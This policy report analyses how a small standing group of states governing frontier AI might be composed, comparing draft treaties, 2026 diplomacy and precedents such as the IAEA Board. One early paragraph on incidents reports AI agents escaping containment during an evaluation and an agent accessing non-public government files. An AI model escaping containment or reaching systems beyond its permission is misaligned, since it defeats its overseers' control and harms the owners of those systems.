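# Membership rules for a small standing group of states governing frontier AI

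## What would such a group decide, and does one exist?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most of the companies that build these systems are in the United States and China, but people in nearly every country use them or are affected by them. Several proposals would therefore put frontier AI under a standing group, a body of a few states that makes decisions and, unlike a summit or a one-off negotiation, exists continuously. As of December 2026, no standing group has binding powers over frontier AI.

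Most designs for such a group start from compute, the capacity to train and run AI. Analysts usually count it in specialised chips or in the operations those chips can perform per second. They measure the size of a single training run, in which a developer builds a model by passing huge amounts of data through it, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation. If 100,000 chips each performed 10^15 useful operations per second for 100 days, the run would come to about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same chips would have to stop after less than 12 days.

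### The decisions at stake

Setting such a cap would be one of the group's main tasks. Its members would have to choose the number, decide who may exceed it and on what conditions, and revise it as developers learn to get more capability out of the same compute. None of these decisions would have to be made within hours, and a few months' delay in revising a cap would do limited harm if the old one stayed in force meanwhile.

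Caps do little unless someone checks compliance, so the members would also decide which data centres and models inspectors may examine, who employs the inspectors and who reads their findings. Sharing the findings is sensitive because a thorough test of a dangerous model can also show people how to misuse it. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University under which evaluators would keep findings confidential if attackers could exploit them.

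The group might also agree which countries may buy chips and under what safeguards. Such controls could matter more than any cap to states with little compute. French President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that every region should develop its own computing power and be able to audit the systems it uses, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). A group that rationed chips would decide how far other countries could follow that advice.

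Serious incidents are different because they leave only hours or days to respond. In July 2026, during an evaluation at the US company OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on his country's Medicare statistics portal, although a government review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. According to Biometric Update, that agent was still in testing and had not been released to any customer. The developer was in the US, but the affected system was in Australia. A standing group would need rules on who must warn whom, how soon, and whether anyone could order a model shut down. A membership that works well for negotiating caps may be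 far too large for such decisions, or include the wrong states.

### Seats, votes and vetoes

A group's founders can name its members in the agreement, or they can set a test and admit every state that passes it. They can also combine the two, and give some members more votes than others. The examples below are invented, except the one on the Security Council.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
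| Permanent seat | A named state holds the seat with no term and no election | The United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom on the UN Security Council |
| Rotating seat | A state holds the seat for a fixed term, then another state takes it | Kenya sits for two years, then South Africa |
| Qualified seat | A state holds the seat only while it meets a stated test | Any state with at least 10% of world compute sits; at 9% it leaves |
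| Veto | One member can block a decision that the others support | Four of five members back a cap, the fifth refuses, and the cap fails |
| Default outcome | What applies if the group fails to agree | Without a decision, a large training run has to wait |
| Weighted vote | The size of a vote depends on a measure such as investment, population or compute | A state with 30% of world compute casts 30 votes out of 100 |
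| Voting power | How often a member's vote changes the result | With 49, 49 and 2 votes and a majority of 51, any two members win, so all three have equal power |
| Seat review | A scheduled or automatic reassessment of who holds seats or how votes are weighted | Every five years the members measure compute again and reassign seats |

The effect of a veto depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens when the group makes no decision. Suppose five states, each with a veto, rule on training runs above a cap. If a run needs the group's approval, any one member can stop any developer. If a run may go ahead unless the group forbids it, the state that hosts the developer can protect it by vetoing the ban.

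### Size, speed and voice

The main argument for a small group is that it can decide faster. Suppose a decision needs every member's consent, and each state has a 99% chance of accepting a given proposal, independently of the others. Five states would all agree 95% of the time, and all 193 members of the United Nations would agree 14% of the time. Real governments bargain and copy one another, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show how even rare objections can make unanimity unlikely in a large group.

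People close to the UN process share the worry. At the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that met in Geneva in July 2026, General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock said that governments need not wait for a structure on which all 193 states agree (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). She was talking about coalitions of willing countries acting to protect children, which is some way from endorsing a privileged few. Matthias Spielkamp of the German civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch similarly objected to the September call for an international institution because a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate and the companies carry on in the meantime. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he proposes that the European Union and the United States enforce the laws they already have. The slowness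 of universal negotiation therefore counts in favour of acting through fewer states, but it doesn't show that those states need a new body.

Secrets are also easier to keep in a small group. A government will share inspectors' findings, software vulnerabilities and the location of chips more readily with four others than with 192. Each additional member brings more officials who could leak this information, and may well be a rival that could use it.

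A large body can decide faster by majority vote than by unanimity, but a majority does not secure the cooperation of the states where the compute is. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States voted against, and the US representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the meeting record in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The majority was enough to appoint experts who assess research, but a vote to inspect American data centres would have achieved very little without American consent.

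The drawback of a small group is that its decisions affect states that had no say in them. A decision by one government had this effect in June 2026, when a US directive required the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports.

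Parliamentarians for Global Action, an international network of legislators, points out that countries without major AI laboratories are building AI into public services and critical infrastructure but have no influence over how companies build or release it. In the February debate, Uruguay's representative spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, and recalled its demand for frameworks with "fair inclusion of developing countries". The case for including them is practical as well as moral, because states outside the group can host data centres, buy chips and shelter developers, and have less reason to apply rules they did not help write.

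The trade-off is therefore sharper for some decisions than for others. An alert about an AI agent loose in a hospital network needs speed and discretion, and an excluded state loses little if the members handle it well and warn whoever is at risk. A rule on who may buy chips could shape economies for a decade, so speed is a much weaker reason to exclude countries from that decision.

### Diplomacy from September to December 2026

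On 21 September 2026, Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched an appeal on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. The appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before release and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to consider founding an international institution that would write standards, make verification possible and convene governments once AI systems pass certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear facilities, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

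News reports give different counts of the signatories. The Finnish presidency's original list has 22 names but covers only 20 states, because the president and the prime minister both signed for Finland and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* also gives 20 states. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, gives 21 countries plus the Commission, probably because Finland was counted twice. More importantly, Stanciuc lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as major AI powers that had not signed by 22 September.

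The call is not binding, and it doesn't specify who would sit on the institution's governing body or how members would vote. It also creates no agency and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Five days after the call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a more formal route, a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, with the IAEA as a reference point for verification and the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations on the convention.

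On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, Arab News reported. The Security Council held a high-level briefing on AI the next day, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among the speakers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the briefing that he opposed a global regulatory body. He urged governments to build their own expertise and institutions and to focus international cooperation on sharing best practices. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Neither position amounts to an offer to join a standing group, and the American one comes close to ruling it out, at least for a body with regulatory powers.

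The company executives wanted more than Kratsios did. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding systems for evaluation and verification. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards and rapid incident reporting. States could take these steps through a standing group, or through ordinary treaties and national agencies.

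The US government has been more willing to deal with China alone. Before Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US had proposed a mechanism for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents with national security implications (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech*). On 25 September the US government announced the alert channel and a regular dialogue on what it prefers to call "superintelligence". Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would continue at a meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that he also warned against illusions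 about their differences.

*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 17 November, more than seven weeks after the announcement, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The two governments may have settled more in private, but the arrangement as publicly described lets each side warn the other without giving either a vote on what the other does. A standing group may grow out of it, since it joins the two states whose consent any such group would most need.

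France used a broader format on 9 November, when Macron convened a remote meeting of governments and companies. The official list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also names Japan as an endorser, but it is not on the Canadian list. Libnanews (2026) reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did stress in a statement after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

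The Paris signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive findings in a shared repository. The companies also committed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting systems down when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. These promises overlap with a standing group's likely agenda on inspections and incidents, but they are voluntary, and oversight stays with national authorities. The French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions regime. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft made these promises to foreign governments even though their own government did not sign. The Chinese government, Google and Meta also stayed out.

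British ministers took part in these talks but signed neither declaration. Prime Minister Andy Burnham joined the Paris meeting and intends to put AI at the forefront of the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed to work towards more compatible international AI governance. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which sets out that agreement, expressly creates no legal rights or obligations.

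The UN's next meeting on AI is an informal General Assembly plenary on responsible AI, due to be held on 15 December. According to Biometric Update, it is meant to build political support ahead of the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. The Dialogue is open to all, and representatives from 170 countries attended its first session. The UN's scientific panel is a standing body, with terms that run to February 2029, but its members are individual experts who assess evidence. Proposals for a group of named states come from outside the UN, mainly from researchers' draft agreements and from the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative.

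## Which states do current proposals include, and what do excluded states object?

The draft agreements differ widely on which states should govern frontier AI. One starts with two states, another with nine, and a third describes the kind of country that would qualify without naming any. China has set up an organisation with 38 founding members and no apparent entry test. Joining an agreement is different from holding a seat on the body that runs it. Most of the drafts aim for nearly every country to accept the rules but would let only a few make them.

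### Groups built around the United States and China

The smallest proposed group would initially have only two members, the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and have the two states form an Executive Council. The council would set policy, approve inspections and appoint the head of a technical body. MIRI is a US non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

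The United States and China get the seats because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough estimates explain why the proposal needs both countries to pause and every other country to accept the rules.

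Other countries could join as ordinary parties and would have a strong reason to, because the draft denies non-parties any AI chips or chip factories that could contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Joining the council would be much harder. Scher and colleagues would enlarge it "as appropriate and necessary" and expect the candidates to be states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. Article III, which creates the council, sets no criteria for admission. Since the council acts by consensus, either founder could presumably keep a third state out.

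The draft allows the council to invite selected parties to its deliberations without giving them a seat. They would receive relevant sensitive information and take part in the debate. Even a state that became a full member would not have all the founders' privileges. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from inspectors representing the US and China, and the article on training names those two countries rather than "members of the council". To give a new member this approval power, one of the main privileges of a seat, negotiators would have to rewrite that article as well as enlarge the council.

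Scher and colleagues say that they deliberately leave the final list of members to negotiation. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which If Anyone Builds It published alongside a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, has the same cap of 10^24 FLOP and much of the same wording, but its council has 15 seats. Five go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and all the parties together elect the other ten for two-year terms, with an equitable spread across regions. The technical rules are nearly identical in the two drafts, so they cannot be what determines the membership. Compared with the two-state version, the 15-state version gives more states a say but gives up some speed and flexibility, which Scher and colleagues say are greatest when few parties have to agree to a change.

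In May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the US with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). He argued that the American lead in AI gives the US an opportunity to create such a body. He presented this as an idea and did not provide a membership list.

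In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI sells that technology, so it has a commercial interest in a body that would widen access on American terms. It is hard to see why China would accept a subordinate place in an organisation led by its main rival. The proposal would give the US leadership, probably the most contentious issue between the two governments, before they have started to negotiate.

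### Groups built around allies and middle powers

The philosopher William MacAskill wants a group of states to build advanced AI rather than stop it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out his plan, "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that mainly Western states founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. He defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The members would jointly fund its development and ban frontier training runs outside the project.

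MacAskill proposes nine founding members. Five belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and already have arrangements for sharing secrets. He adds the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because chip production depends on them. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines.

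The supply chain matters to MacAskill partly because it gives states bargaining power. He imagines a few democracies forming a coalition before negotiating with the United States, since together they would check American power better than any of them could alone. They could offer to share costs and secure the supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chipmaking machines. He concedes that many of these threats are far from likely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close.

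Any other government could become a non-founding member by buying equity in the project and accepting its rules, although the US would hold a majority of the votes. Very large companies could buy non-voting equity. The members could decide by a supermajority to refuse an applicant, even one willing to pay and comply. China would be welcome as a non-founding member, but MacAskill leaves it off the founding list because he presumes the US would not accept it there.

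Countries outside the project could be "in good standing" if they stopped training frontier models and did not attack the members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity, and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and is sure many of the details are wrong.

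Two earlier proposals contain parts of this design. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a single, highly secure institution with a monopoly on developing advanced AI. The signatories would enforce a moratorium everywhere else and share the benefits among themselves. They explicitly set aside political feasibility, which is MacAskill's starting point.

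In a July 2025 paper, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that an international agency certify national rules on frontier AI, and that states without certification be barred from importing advanced chips. He combines this with a development project run by the US and its allies. Of these proposals, his import rule comes closest to a qualification that any state could work towards, but certification would let a country import chips without giving it a seat.

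*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo hosted by the University of Oxford, proposes a different kind of group, made up of "bridge powers". These are countries that have significant AI talent, data and computing infrastructure but could not sustain frontier development alone. The definition excludes the US and China because they can sustain it alone. The memo does not list the members, but its examples are mostly European, such as the Jupiter supercomputer in Germany, and one of its charts compares the US and China with the rest of the G7.

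Abecassis and colleagues argue that such countries must otherwise either depend on American or Chinese systems, which their suppliers could restrict or switch off, or avoid those systems and fall behind. By pooling compute, researchers and data, they could build competitive models of their own. Countries could take part at levels ranging from founding member to research partner, and the founders would work out the terms. The partnership would have no authority over American or Chinese developers, so it is not a standing group in the full sense. Its members would hope to gain influence over international rules by having their own frontier model.

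A group without the US would have far less computing power. According to the memo's chart, the G7 countries other than the US had the equivalent of about 79,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the US. Abecassis and colleagues answer that clever research can make up for some of the gap, citing France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek, which came close to the frontier with less money. They acknowledge that adequate computing power means, in practice, American-made chips. A partnership meant to reduce dependence on the US would therefore, at first, need the US government to allow the sales.

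### What earns a state its place

These lists reflect four reasons for choosing a state. The table shows which states each reason favours and whether Taiwan, which no proposal names as a founder, would qualify under it.

| Reason | States it favours | Where it matters most | Would Taiwan qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to build frontier AI | The United States and China | Scher and colleagues | Probably not, as it has no leading AI developer |
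| Control of the chip supply chain | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan | Forethought | Yes, it makes most AI chips |
| Existing trust | The Five Eyes | Forethought | In part, through its security ties with the US |
| Shared political values | Democracies | Forethought; Abecassis and colleagues | Yes |

The ability to build frontier AI is the easiest reason for membership to defend if the group's purpose is to restrain developers, because a cap on training has little effect on a country that could never reach it. But this rule rewards the states that created the risk, and gives others a motive to build their own capacity so that they will be consulted.

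A membership criterion based on control of the supply chain admits countries that could block a training run even if they couldn't carry one out themselves. This makes sense for a group that plans to ration chips, but the cutoff is hard to set because an AI chip passes through companies in many countries, and suppliers of memory, chemicals or packaging could all claim to be essential.

The two main drafts differ on whether members need to trust each other. MacAskill chooses the Five Eyes because they already share secrets, and a joint project would have many to keep. Scher and colleagues choose the US and China although they distrust each other, and support each side's own efforts to check on the other. States developing AI together need mutual trust, but an arms-control agreement is most useful between states that lack it, so a list of members suited to joint development may be a poor one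 for enforcing a cap.

MacAskill argues for shared values among members because a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country. Each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks, and relatively few democratic leaders want to rule as autocrats. This is a plausible argument about how members would use their power, but it gives no reason to think that China would observe limits set by a club that excluded it for its political system.

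### Taiwan

Taiwan is the hard case for membership. The Taiwanese company TSMC is the leading manufacturer of AI chips, so any group that wants to count new chips as they leave the factory needs Taiwan's cooperation. But most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, and China, which claims the island as part of its territory, would probably refuse to join a body that admitted it as one.

Forethought's plan leaves Taiwan off the founding list to make Chinese participation more likely. Taiwan could apply later, and the draft treaty invites it under the name "Chinese Taipei" as one of several "economic areas". The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum provides a precedent for this wording. Its members are formally economies rather than states, and both China and Chinese Taipei joined in 1991. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could apparently buy equity, since the plan admits companies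 worth more than $1 trillion, but it would have no vote.

Delaying Taiwan's membership as a concession to China might bring the second-largest AI power into the group. But if China stays out, the founders will have excluded the most important chip producer for nothing, and treated it worse than Germany or Japan on the criterion that earned those countries their places. They could reduce this risk by leaving Taiwan's status open until Beijing answered, but that would give Beijing a reason to delay its answer.

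Scher and colleagues propose that Taiwan follow the agreement without being a party to it, modeled on Taiwan's relationship to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Taiwan considers itself bound by the NPT's principles, and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a trilateral agreement with Taiwan and the United States. This shows that inspectors can work in a place whose statehood is disputed.

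The nuclear precedent is an imperfect guide to AI, however. The government in Taipei had signed the NPT in 1968, when it still held China's seat at the UN, so it already had a commitment to uphold. An AI agreement would place new restrictions on Taiwan's most valuable industry, and a council consisting of the US and China could tighten them. The IAEA's inspectors also work for an international agency, whereas under the MIRI draft some training runs would need approval from Chinese government inspectors on site. Taiwan would have obvious reasons to refuse entry to officials of a government that claims its territory.

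Read literally, Article I of the draft would bar Taiwan, as a non-party, from having the factories that make most of the world's AI chips. The special arrangement would therefore have to exempt Taiwan from this ban, specify who may inspect its plants, and be in place on the day the agreement took effect. Observer status would also be worth negotiating, since it would at least let Taiwan hear and answer proposals about its own industry.

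### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's initiative has avoided most of these choices by admitting states without an evident test of computing power, political system or alliance. The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that the signatories include ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. The full list in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed*, an unusual source for diplomatic news, matches those counts and adds Nicaragua, bringing the total to 29.

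Dominica then signed the agreement on 30 July, and Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania signed the next day, according to 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). On 9 November Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said that there were 38 founding members and that China would welcome more, according to 第一财经's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). These reports name 37 countries, so one founding member remains unidentified. None of the 37 belongs to the G7 or the European Union, and none is on MacAskill's list of founders.

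It is less clear whether the agreement is in force. China's legislature decided to ratify it on 6 November, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). Three days later, Guo said that China was the first country to do so, but also spoke of the organisation as still being set up. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian government decree that accepted the agreement, so the two dates may have been confused. Without confirmation from the Chinese government, which keeps the official copy of the treaty, it is safer to say only that 38 states have reportedly signed up to the organisation and that China has ratified the agreement.

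Its tasks are also much less demanding than those in the closed proposals. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The aims in RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) include wider access to AI technologies and services, and Klerk.ru mentions joint research, education and the coordination of national strategies. Guo emphasised practical cooperation with the Global South (developing countries). A government can agree to all of this without admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres or giving up any training runs.

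The speed of enrolment is therefore weak evidence that open membership would work for a body with binding powers. It does show that many countries want a place in some AI organisation and will accept one from China. Taiwan has no realistic way to join, and open membership doesn't guarantee members equal influence. China initiated the organisation, hosts its headquarters and is probably the only member with companies near the AI frontier.

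### Objections to closed groups

Governments are not negotiating any of the closed drafts, so they have had little reason to reject one by name. Their objections come from wider debates on AI, and some of the sharpest criticism comes from the drafts' own proposers.

One objection is that AI risks cross borders, while the group's authority may not extend beyond its members. When an OpenAI agent gained access to the Australian Medicare portal, the country affected was on MacAskill's list of founders but not on MIRI's council. Many of the countries affected by a future incident would be on neither. A closed group also cannot stop developers from moving to countries outside it. Scher and colleagues accept this point and want a halt to cover the whole world, with sanctions where incentives fail. A worldwide halt would address the limits of the group's authority but strengthen the political objection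 to exclusion, because countries with no seat would have to obey.

The nine founding members in MacAskill's plan have roughly 760 million people between them, about 9% of the world's population, and none is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. A council of the US and China would cover more people, about 21%, but would give no other region a seat. According to Supercar Blondie, Xi argued at the July conference in Shanghai that AI should benefit more countries instead of being controlled by a few. The argument suits China's interests, particularly because China would be one of the few under the MIRI draft. The Group of 77 had asked for the same thing at the General Assembly in February.

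MacAskill himself calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" in a note for Forethought. His main remedy is compensation, with 10% of the project's equity reserved for countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. If every country outside the founding nine qualified, one with 50 million people would own about 0.06% of the project. That stake could be worth a great deal if AGI proved as valuable as he expects. It would not give the country a say in the project's decisions, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board.

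Compensation of this kind also depends on the members keeping their word. Access to models or chips is the main reward in MacAskill's plan, in Belfield's and in Altman's, and the country that provides it can withdraw it. This can happen quickly, even to allies, as it did when the US directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Seven months earlier, Abecassis and colleagues had warned that suppliers could threaten dependent countries with a full cut-off. A government outside the group may therefore benefit more from a vote on the conditions of access than from a promise of generous access.

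A third worry is that exclusion produces rival clubs. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that within about six weeks the G7 hosted AI executives at Évian, the UN held its Global Dialogue in Geneva, and China prepared a conference in Shanghai. An allied project, a Chinese-led organisation and a bridge-power partnership could easily coexist. This would do little harm if one trained civil servants and another tested models, but it would be dangerous if two were racing to build the same systems, or if countries could escape one club's limits by buying chips from another. MacAskill lists racing or conflict with China as a possible disadvantage of his plan compared with one led by the UN.

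### How the proposers reply

Supporters of a small group mainly reply that a fairer one would never form. MacAskill thinks his plan is more feasible than a UN-led project, less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council and less dependent on concessions to authoritarian governments. He also thinks the realistic alternative is American control with no foreign check, whether through a government project or private companies. If that is right, a small and unjust group could still leave most countries better off than no group, provided the other founders could restrain the US.

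Scher and colleagues expect the membership problem to ease with time. They think an agreement between the United States and China would attract nearly every other country, through the two governments' influence and benefits such as security and access to permitted AI infrastructure. They also propose reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. Other countries could use those early stages to bargain for seats before submitting their chips to monitoring.

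The closed proposals are not close to adoption themselves, which weakens the argument that they are feasible. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not exist. All of the closed proposals except the bridge-power partnership require the United States, but being small has not been enough to make them acceptable to the US government, which told the Security Council in September that it opposed a global regulatory body.

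Events since September support some proposed membership lists more than others. The alert channel between the US and China gives modest support to MIRI's choice of founders, because the two governments agreed on it without waiting for allies or the UN. The Paris declaration in November brought together several middle powers, including France, Canada and the Netherlands. This suggests some interest in the kind of cooperation Abecassis and colleagues want, though the signatories agreed to evaluate models rather than build one. Nothing comparable has happened for the nine-country project. MacAskill expected this, since he thinks its best chance would come with a sudden change in political opinion.

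Feasibility also cannot justify every restriction in these plans. It may explain why the US and China must both consent to a cap, or why a laboratory should not share its secrets with 193 governments, but not why other countries should be unable to see the reasons for a decision, speak before the members take it, or learn what they would have to do to earn a seat. The MIRI draft already allows selected countries into the council's deliberations. Giving every affected country the right to a hearing and publishing criteria for admitting new members would only slightly reduce the speed that the founders value.

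## How have other international bodies chosen their leading members?

Several international organisations admit almost any country but reserve places on their governing bodies for the states that matter most in their field. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists two of them, the IAEA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), among the precedents for a body that would set AI safety standards and might monitor compliance. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the Antarctic Treaty have similar rules.

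| Body | Reserved places | Who applies the test, and when | Wording of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors | 13 of 35 | The outgoing Board, every year | "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" |
| ICAO Council | 10 of the 36 seats filled in 2025, plus 12 for states that provide air navigation facilities | All members, every three years | "of chief importance in air transport" |
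| IMO Council | 10 of 40 for shipping, plus 10 for trade | All members, every two years | "largest interest" in shipping services or in seaborne trade |
| ILO Governing Body | 10 of the 28 government seats | The Governing Body, "as occasion requires" | "of chief industrial importance" |
| Antarctic Treaty | No fixed number: 12 original parties and 17 later ones | The existing decision-makers, when a country applies | "substantial scientific research activity" |

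None of these tests contains a number that a state must reach. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who interprets the words.

### The IAEA: sitting members choose

The IAEA's Board of Governors runs the agency between annual meetings of the General Conference, where every member has a vote. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, "including the production of source materials" such as uranium. The Statute, the agency's founding treaty, lists eight regions, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any region that has none of the ten. This currently brings the designated seats to 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Elected members cannot stand again immediately, but designated members can return every year.

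Governments saw the weakness of this wording before the agency existed. Mayhew (2026) recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* that, in the negotiations of 1955 and 1956, Egypt argued that countries claiming superiority in atomic energy should have to prove it. Burma feared a monopoly, and India warned that a few industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". The Statute nevertheless required no proof. By 1969 the United States itself called the designated seats "11 de facto permanent members".

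The membership lists that Mayhew reproduces support that description. Nine of the ten states designated as most advanced in 1957 held such seats again in both 1963 and 1973. The exception was Brazil, which held the Latin American seat in 1957 and 1973 but not in 1963, when Argentina had it. The two may have agreed to take turns.

New powers have mostly entered because members created seats for them. An amendment that took effect in 1973 raised the number of top places from five to nine, and West Germany and Italy joined the designated members that year. In 1984 the Board agreed "unanimously and even without any discussion" to add a place for China. By then its members had argued for seven years, without result, about a few more elected seats for Africa, the Middle East and South Asia.

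South Africa lost its designated seat on the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in June 1977, when the Board chose Egypt for the African seat because of objections to apartheid. South Africa had a far more developed nuclear industry than Egypt. It later returned, and MyPressportal's *South Africa successfully concludes its term as Chair* (2017) describes it as a designated member that had just chaired the Board for a year. The "most advanced" wording in the IAEA's rule for designating members did not change in that time.

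The original Statute also had a stricter rule, which named four uranium producers (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal). Two of them would sit at a time, and none could hold a seat two years running. The rule required no judgement, but it excluded all other producers from these seats. Members had to amend the Statute to remove the category, which lasted until 1973.

### ICAO and the IMO: all members vote

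All members of ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, elect its Council. ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention of 1944, requires the Assembly to give "adequate representation" to three groups: states of chief importance in air transport, other states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and states whose election ensures that every major region is represented. The convention doesn't define "chief importance" or divide the seats among the groups, so the Assembly decides before each election how many seats each group gets. Candidates choose which group to stand in, and voting is by secret ballot. To win, a candidate needs support from a majority of the states voting. A candidate that fails in one group may stand in the next.

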